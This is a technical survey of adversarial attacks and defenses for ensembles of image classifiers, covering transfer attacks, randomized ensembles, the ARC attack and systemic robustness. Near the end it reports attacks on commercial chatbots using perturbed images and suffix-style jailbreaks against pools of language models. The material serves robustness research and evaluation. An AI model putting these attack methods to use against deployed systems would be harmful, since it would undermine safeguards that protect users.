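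Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, argue that discarding the conflicting parts of the gradients also loses useful information, and propose rotating those parts into compatible directions instead. They study surface patterns that hide objects from detectors, and report that models with very similar gradients add little variety and that models with very different gradients conflict too much.

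Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend CWA, among other methods, for large sets of models. CWA encourages the models' gradients to point in similar directions. It looks for an image close to a good adversarial example for each model, in a region where every model's loss is fairly flat. With CWA or SVRE, the averaged gradient didn't collapse as they added models.

### Comparison with DeepFool-style constraints

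Like DeepFool, the attacks of Megyeri and colleagues estimate the distance to each model's decision boundary by dividing the model's score gap by the length of the gap's gradient. Multiplying one model's logits by ten multiplies both the gap and the gradient's length by ten, so the estimated distance stays the same. In the example with A and B, their PINV method reaches (0.2, 1) in one step.

With averaged logits, the same change makes a model ten times as influential. MI-FGSM doesn't prevent this because it normalizes the gradient after combining the models. Min-max weighting can compensate by changing the weights, but it still compares losses instead of distances.

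| | Averaged loss | Min-max weighting | DeepFool-style constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set in advance | Perturbation budget | Perturbation budget | Required labels |
| Aim | Raise the average loss | Fool the most resistant model | Meet every model's condition with a short step |
| Stops | After a set number of steps | After a set number of steps | When all labels match, or at an iteration limit |
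| Best use | Transfer to unseen models | Fooling all known models within a budget | Estimating the joint distance |

Repeating a fixed-budget attack with smaller and smaller budgets can also estimate the joint distance. This takes more computation, but running a min-max attack this way would be a useful check on the distances that Megyeri and colleagues found.

### Known and unseen models

An image that fools every known model may not transfer, because the attack can exploit peculiarities of those models. Dong and colleagues compare this to overfitting, with the known models as training data and the unseen model as the test. When they attacked one ImageNet network, Inception v3, and tested the images on Inception v4, they got these success rates:

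| Attack | Known model | Unseen model |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100% | 22.8% |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100% | 48.8% |

Repeating the step made the attack stronger against the known network but weaker against the unseen one. Adding momentum to I-FGSM more than doubled its transfer, although the attack fooled the known network every time with or without momentum. An attacker therefore can't use success on known models to predict which images will transfer best.

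Transfer also depends on perturbation size. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the known models' boundaries, so an unseen model whose boundary is slightly farther away will still classify the image correctly. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 brightness levels fooled the known ImageNet network but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, the unseen networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly. Getting an unseen network to give a particular wrong label was much harder. Images made with one network almost never did this, but many of those made with several networks did.

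A high average transfer rate can also hide individual models that resist the attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest in which 91 untargeted attacks faced 107 defenses that the attackers had not seen. The winning attack, from the team that developed MI-FGSM, succeeded 78% of the time on average but only 14% of the time against its hardest defense. The runner-up averaged almost the same, 77.7%, but reached 34% against its hardest defense. An image that fools every defense must also fool the hardest one, so even the runner-up could have fooled all the defenses at once on at most 34% of the images.

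### Does transfer grow with the number of models?

The largest test comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who made images with up to 64 ImageNet networks and tried them on seven others. They used CWA together with random changes to the image's frequency content, an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and five target labels. The success rate followed the formula

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

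where $T$ is the number of known models and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds the same number of percentage points. If the success rate were 20% with one model and 25% with two, the formula would predict 50% with 64 models, but it would take 65,536 models to reach 100%. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the convergence exponential, but a logarithmic law means that each further gain takes twice as many models as the last.

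Using more of the same undefended networks also raised the success rate against defended models, by more than 20 percentage points for adversarially trained models and by more than 70 for a defense that removes noise from images.

Another test used 12 CLIP image encoders, networks trained to match pictures with text, to attack commercial chatbots of 2024. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, GPT-4o mentioned the target object in its descriptions of 99% of images when the target was a cat, but only 52% when it was a car.

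Liu, Chen and colleagues also prove that the gap between the loss of the attack's image and the best possible loss shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ as $T$ grows. The proof assumes that the known models are independent random samples from the same population as the unseen ones. The researchers acknowledge that real networks don't strictly meet this condition and that the theorem doesn't directly explain their measurements. For cross-entropy, the predicted gap is about $D/2T$, where $D$ is the number of pixel values. With 150,528 values and 64 models, this formula gives 1,176, far above the measured losses of at most about 10, so the theorem concerns much larger sets of models than anyone has used.

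*Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the models are independent. It gives an upper bound on how far an attack falls short of the best possible average loss. The bound is tighter when there are more models, when the models are simpler, and when their parameters depend less on one another. In tests with up to 18 small networks, adding models consistently raised the attack's success rate on an unseen ResNet-18.

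They also split the average squared loss over all models into two parts:

$$\text{average loss} = (\text{mean prediction} - y)^2 + \text{variance of the predictions}$$

They conclude from this that attackers should choose models that are strong and diverse. But a higher average loss doesn't always mean that more models are wrong. Suppose the correct label is $y = 1$ and a model is wrong when its prediction is negative. If two models predict −1, both are wrong and the average loss is 4. If they predict −3 and 1, the average loss is 8, but only the first is wrong. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, the variance was at most about a tenth of the loss, so it had little direct effect.

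Adding models to an attack doesn't always help if the attacker combines them badly. Ma and colleagues write that success improves with the number of known models, but their CIFAR-10 results include an exception. Images made with two vision transformers and equal weights fooled unseen transformers 43.7% of the time and unseen convolutional networks 32.8% of the time. When they added two convolutional networks to the attack, those rates fell to 10.0% and 17.4%. The cause could be conflicting gradients or much larger gradients from the added networks, but Ma and colleagues didn't measure either. With HEAT, adding the networks reduced success on unseen transformers less, from 58.2% to 47.0%, and slightly raised success on convolutional networks.

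An attacker can also use only some of the models at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) proposes changing the selection from one step to the next. Using three of four models at a time gave an average success rate of 45.2% on eight unseen models, the same as using all four at every step, and reduced memory use from 18.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. Using two of the four at a time gave 44.4%, while using the same three models at every step gave 40.6%.

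## Does using several models protect against a joint attack?

A defender who uses several models hopes that they fail on different perturbations, so that no single small perturbation fools them all. In careful tests, this diversity has usually added only a few percentage points of robust accuracy. Several larger reported gains disappeared when other researchers ran stronger attacks.

How much protection several models give depends on how the defender uses them. The defender can combine their outputs into one answer, as in a model ensemble, or pick one model at random for each input so the attacker doesn't know which one will classify the image. In a market, different people rely on different models, and an attacker who wants to harm many people can send out several perturbed images instead of one.

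Suppose three models label an image correctly, and the attacker's budget is large enough to fool each of them separately. The outcome depends on how many models a single perturbation can fool:

| Most models one perturbation can fool | Majority vote | Random choice | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Correct | Wrong a third of the time | Three images fool everyone |
| Two | Wrong if both give the same label | Wrong two thirds of the time | Two images fool everyone |
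| Three | Wrong if at least two give the same label | Always wrong | One image fools everyone |

### Training for diversity

Networks trained separately on the same data often make similar predictions, which helps adversarial examples transfer between them. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained the members of an ensemble together and rewarded them for disagreeing only about the incorrect labels, because disagreement about the correct label would reduce accuracy. For a picture of a dog, one network might assign its remaining probability to cats and frogs, and another to trucks and ships.

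To measure this, they take the probabilities that each network gives to the wrong labels and scale the list to length 1. For two networks, diversity is $1 - \cos^2 t$, where $t$ is the angle between the lists. It is 1 if the networks spread their leftover probability over entirely different labels and 0 if they spread it in the same proportions. For more networks, it is the squared volume that the lists span. Training then rewards

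$$\alpha H + \beta \log(\text{diversity})$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is larger when the ensemble spreads its probability more widely. Without $H$, the networks would ideally give all their probability to the correct label, leaving nothing to diversify.

For three small ResNets on CIFAR-10, the method raised robust accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.01. The ensemble's accuracy on clean images improved slightly, and adversarial examples made for one member transferred less often to the others.

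The gain came from an attack that had not converged. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. PGD starts from a random point, so a pixel that began near one end of its permitted range could not reach the other end. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a more thorough attack on the same networks:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
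| PGD as in the original test | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| Adding an attack that follows the decision boundary | 5% |
| Repeating that attack on the remaining images | 0% |

The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves along the boundary toward it, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck.

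Two other ensembles in the same paper did little better. In one, each network answered a different yes-or-no question about the classes, and the pattern of answers determined the label. Its reported robust accuracy of 57% fell to under 5% after the attackers removed a numerically unstable calculation from the gradient. The other took a majority vote among three networks, two of which used low-precision arithmetic. Ordinary PGD on the three networks' average probabilities reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 1.5%.

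The rule that combines the predictions can mask gradients. A defense called "Ensemble everything everywhere" takes predictions from several layers of one network, which receives the image at several noisy resolutions. For each class, it normalizes the layers' scores and returns the third highest instead of the average. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) measured a robust accuracy of 62% on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. They then attacked a version that used a plain average and tested the resulting images on the real defense, which lowered robust accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to 11%.

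Later training methods define diversity in other ways. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists several, including GAL, which discourages the networks from sharing vulnerable directions, and TRS, which makes their gradients perpendicular and smooth. DVERGE trains the networks to have different weaknesses. The choice among them may not matter much, since *Two is Better than One* (2025) compares four such methods in ensembles of compact networks and the results differ by at most 2.3 percentage points.

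### Choosing models that share few errors

A defender can also train more networks than necessary and keep a diverse selection. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) look for mutual errors, which are single perturbations of limited size that make two networks wrong at once. They combine the two networks into one with a shared input and run a verifier on it, a program that either finds such a perturbation or proves that none exists.

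Each network's uniqueness score is then 100% minus the average share of images on which it has a mutual error with another member. If a network has mutual errors with the other four members on 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the images, its score is 90%. The method replaces a low-scoring member with an unused network that would score higher, and repeats this until no replacement helps.

Amir and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks with 30 hidden units each and split them into two ensembles of five. They computed the scores on 200 images of the digit zero that all ten networks labelled correctly. In the first ensemble, replacing either of the two lowest-scoring members with a network from the second raised robust accuracy on 200 random test images, which included other digits. Ordinary accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. Replacing a high-scoring member of the second ensemble with a worse candidate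 reduced robust accuracy, as expected.

These experiments don't show that diversity caused the improvement. The method may just have found networks that are individually harder to fool, since such networks also have few mutual errors.

Checking pairs of networks is much easier than checking a whole ensemble. On MNIST, 35% of the tests of a full ensemble had not finished after 24 hours, while only about 1% of the tests on pairs ran out of time. But even if no two members can be wrong together, an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can still be wrong, because one network that is very confident in a wrong label can outweigh the others.

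The verifier's results also show that a weak joint attack can make an ensemble look more diverse than it is. In 108,000 tests on pairs, the verifier found 49,978 mutual errors, while the best of three FGSM-based attacks found only 27,703. The two MNIST ensembles had average uniqueness scores of 83% and 93% when measured with that attack, but 55% and 77% when measured with the verifier. A stronger attack, such as one with min-max weighting, might have come closer to the verifier's count.

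### Random choice and the ARC attack

Game theory gives a reason to choose models at random. An attacker can tailor a perturbation to a fixed classifier, but choosing the classifier at random can give every perturbation some chance of failing. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), an optimal pair of random strategies for defender and attacker exists, even when no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

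Pinot and colleagues turned this idea into a defense in 2020. They adversarially trained one network, then trained a second on adversarial examples made for the first. For each input, the defense used the first network about 90% of the time and the second otherwise. Its robust accuracy appeared to be about 15 percentage points higher than that of a single adversarially trained network.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that the gain was an artifact of the test. The attacker knows both networks and the probability of each being used, but not which one will respond, so the attacker tries to lower the expected accuracy. The original test instead used PGD to raise the expected loss. The gradient of that loss is a weighted sum of the networks' gradients, so it may point toward a boundary that belongs to neither network.

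Suppose models A and B are equally likely to respond, with score gaps

$$g_A = 1 - r_1, \qquad g_B = 1 - r_2$$

and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1.1. The expected loss is highest at about (0.78, 0.78), where both gaps are still 0.22 and both models are correct. The test would report 100% accuracy. But the perturbation (1.1, 0) fools A, which cuts the expected accuracy to 50%.

More computation doesn't solve this problem, because the attack is already maximizing the wrong loss. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave PGD ten random restarts, the measured robust accuracy of a pair of ResNet-20s rose from 61.1% to 63.0%.

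Their own attack, ARC, considers the models one at a time. For linear models with two classes it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation and put the models in order of probability, the likeliest first.
2. For the next model, use DeepFool's formula to find the distance to its boundary and the shortest direction there.
3. If the boundary is within the budget, add enough of that direction to the current perturbation to cross it. Rescale the total to the full budget.
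4. Keep the new perturbation unless it raises the expected accuracy.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for each remaining model.

In the example, ARC first moves to (1.1, 0) and fools A. The step for B leads to about (0.11, 1.09), which fools B but not A, so the expected accuracy stays at 50%.

For deep networks, ARC goes through the models repeatedly. It linearizes each one at the current image, limits the size of each round's step and keeps the total perturbation within the budget. Like DeepFool, it can save time by considering only a few candidate classes. On CIFAR-100, using four made the attack more than 14 times faster without weakening it.

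Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if all the models are linear and classify the original input correctly, ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever such a perturbation exists within the budget. But ARC doesn't always fool as many models as possible. If the budget in the example were 1.5, the perturbation (1.06, 1.06) would fool both models, and PGD on the expected loss would find it. A single pass of ARC would end at about (0.66, 1.35), which fools only B, so a careful evaluator would run both attacks.

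The table gives robust accuracy for Pinot and colleagues' defense under L-infinity attacks, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets:

| Network and dataset | Single network | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
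| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In every case, the pair was less robust than its first network alone.

ARC also exposed a problem with judging diversity by transfer. Dbouk and Shanbhag chose with equal probability among three networks trained with DVERGE. Each network withstood about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, so attacking one network at a time would have left the expected accuracy at about 58%. PGD on the expected loss reduced it to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%. An image that any of the three networks still classifies correctly counts for at least a third in the expected accuracy, so under ARC a single perturbation must have left all three wrong on at least 55% of the images.

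Low transfer means only that the shortest perturbation that fools one model doesn't fool another. A somewhat longer perturbation may still fool both, as when the two models' decision boundaries are perpendicular.

### When random choice helps

The same researchers then worked out when a randomized defense can succeed. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, define a model's risk $\eta$ as the share of images on which the attacker can make it wrong. For two models, let $P$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same perturbation. If $P$ is greater than the difference between the two risks, the best policy is to use each model half the time, with a combined risk of

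$$\frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P}{2}$$

Otherwise, the defender should always use the more robust model.

If both models have a risk of 50% and $P$ is 10%, choosing between them at random lowers the risk to 45%. If the second model's risk is 65% instead, the 15-point difference exceeds $P$ and random choice no longer helps. Pinot and colleagues' second network had a risk of 100%, so with a ResNet-20 as the first network, $P$ would have had to exceed 46% for random choice to help.

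The risk of choosing a model at random never exceeds that of the worst model, but the risk of averaging can. Suppose the attacker can fool only A on one image and only B on another. Each model has a risk of 50%, and so does a random choice between them. But if the fooled model's gap falls to −5 on each image while the other's stays at 1, the averaged logits are wrong on both images, and the averaging ensemble's risk is 100%.

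Dbouk and Shanbhag also propose a training method, BARRE. It starts with an adversarially trained network, copies it, and trains the copy on perturbations made against the whole random mixture. Further networks follow in the same way. The table compares BARRE with independent adversarial training from different random starting weights. It gives robust accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255:

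| Network | One | Several, trained independently | Several, trained with BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (five) | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1 (five) | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18 (four) | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

BARRE gained 3.4 to 5.4 percentage points of robust accuracy over a single network, and training the networks independently, without trying to make them different, achieved most of that gain. The defender has to store every network but runs only one per image, so each prediction takes no more computation than with a single network. An ensemble that averages four ResNet-18s reached almost the same robust accuracy with four times the computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that one larger adversarially trained network can match such an ensemble with the same computation.

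These gains are far smaller than diversity could offer in theory. For $m$ models that each have risk $\eta$, the lowest possible risk is $\eta/m$, which requires that no perturbation fool two of them. For four ResNet-18s with a risk of 51% each, that would be about 13%, or a robust accuracy of 87%. The actual robust accuracy is 52%, so one perturbation can often fool several adversarially trained networks.

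### Pools of models with different users

In a market with many models, an attacker can use several perturbed inputs rather than one that fools every model. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) define systemic adversarial robustness as the smallest number of different perturbed inputs that together fool a given share of the models, divided by the total number of models.

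Suppose the attacker wants to fool eight of ten models. If no single perturbed image fools eight, but one fools five and another fools three more, the measure is 0.2. If every model requires its own image, the measure is 0.8. If the attacker can't fool eight models at all, it is 1 by definition.

Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily. They attack all the models jointly, set aside the models that the perturbed image fools, and attack the rest with a new perturbation of the original image. They repeat this until they have fooled enough models. If a joint attack fools none, they attack one model alone.

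The greedy method can use more images than necessary. Suppose there are six models to fool and three possible images, which fool models {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. The first two images together fool all six models, but the greedy method starts with the third because it fools the most, and then needs both of the others to fool models 3 and 6.

If $k^*$ is the true minimum and $\hat k$ the estimate, then

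$$k^* \le \hat k \le \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^*$$

where $\tau$ is the number of models to fool. The attack must always fool at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining models that the best possible input would fool. For 17 of 20 models and a perfect attack, the estimate is at most 3.8 times too high. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, it could be 6.7 times too high. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ for a real attack, so the formula doesn't give a usable error bar.

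The first experiment compared three pools of 20 MNIST networks. In the first pool, the networks differed only in their starting weights. In the second, they also differed in training data and regularization, and in the third, the most diverse, they differed in architecture too. With an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the most diverse pool had much higher systemic robustness than the others, and its robustness was still the highest at larger budgets.

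Some of that lead may have other causes. The most diverse pool consisted mainly of convolutional networks and had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, so its members may have been harder to fool individually. The joint attack also follows the models' average loss, which works poorly when their gradients conflict, so it may have missed more shared weaknesses in the diverse pool than in the uniform ones.

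In a second experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared the same networks before and after distillation, which trains "student" models on a "teacher" model's outputs. This avoided comparing different architectures. A ResNet-18 labelled 240,000 images of handwritten digits, and 20 students from the diverse pool trained on those labels. The attacker then needed substantially fewer distinct images to fool 85% of the students, although the success rate of attacks on individual students hardly changed. Testing each model separately would therefore have missed the new shared weakness. The students also trained on the same new images, which may explain part of the effect.

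The other experiments concern language models. Here the attacker adds text to a harmful request, and an attack succeeds if a separate classifier judges the model's answer harmful. The table gives the average number of different attacks needed to succeed against every model in a pool:

| Pool | Original models | After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
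|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

A third pool contained ten small models. Training them on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lowered systemic robustness by 15.0% when the target was 85% of the pool. The models' individual robustness fell by 5.3%, so shared weaknesses may not explain the whole change.

### How much diversity can add

If an attacker knows all the models, geometry limits how much their diversity can protect against a joint attack. Training on SuperDeepFool's examples moved a single CIFAR-10 network's boundary about 11 times farther away. With flat, perpendicular boundaries, the distance needed to fool every network at once grows only with the square root of the number of networks, so a defender would need more than 120 ordinary networks to match that one robust network. If the directions to every pair of boundaries had a cosine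 of just 0.01, no number of networks would be enough, because the joint distance could never exceed ten times that of one network.

Diversity should help more against an attacker who knows only some of the models. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) reports a test on ten animal classifiers of nearly equal accuracy. Adversarial examples made for one classifier greatly reduced that classifier's accuracy but transferred poorly to the other nine. Switching to another classifier could therefore help a defender who notices an attack, at least until the attacker learns of the switch.

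Even this protection isn't reliable. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tests ensembles that detect intrusions into computer networks. All were accurate on ordinary data, but transferred adversarial examples fooled them 52% to 60% of the time, depending on how the ensemble combined its models' predictions.

Making each model more robust can also make the models more alike. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), lowering the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change with its input, made each member of an ensemble more robust, but adversarial examples then transferred more often between members. The paper's training method, LOTOS, reduces this transfer and makes the ensemble more robust to black-box attacks and ordinary noise. Both are easier to withstand than a joint attack with full knowledge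 of every member.
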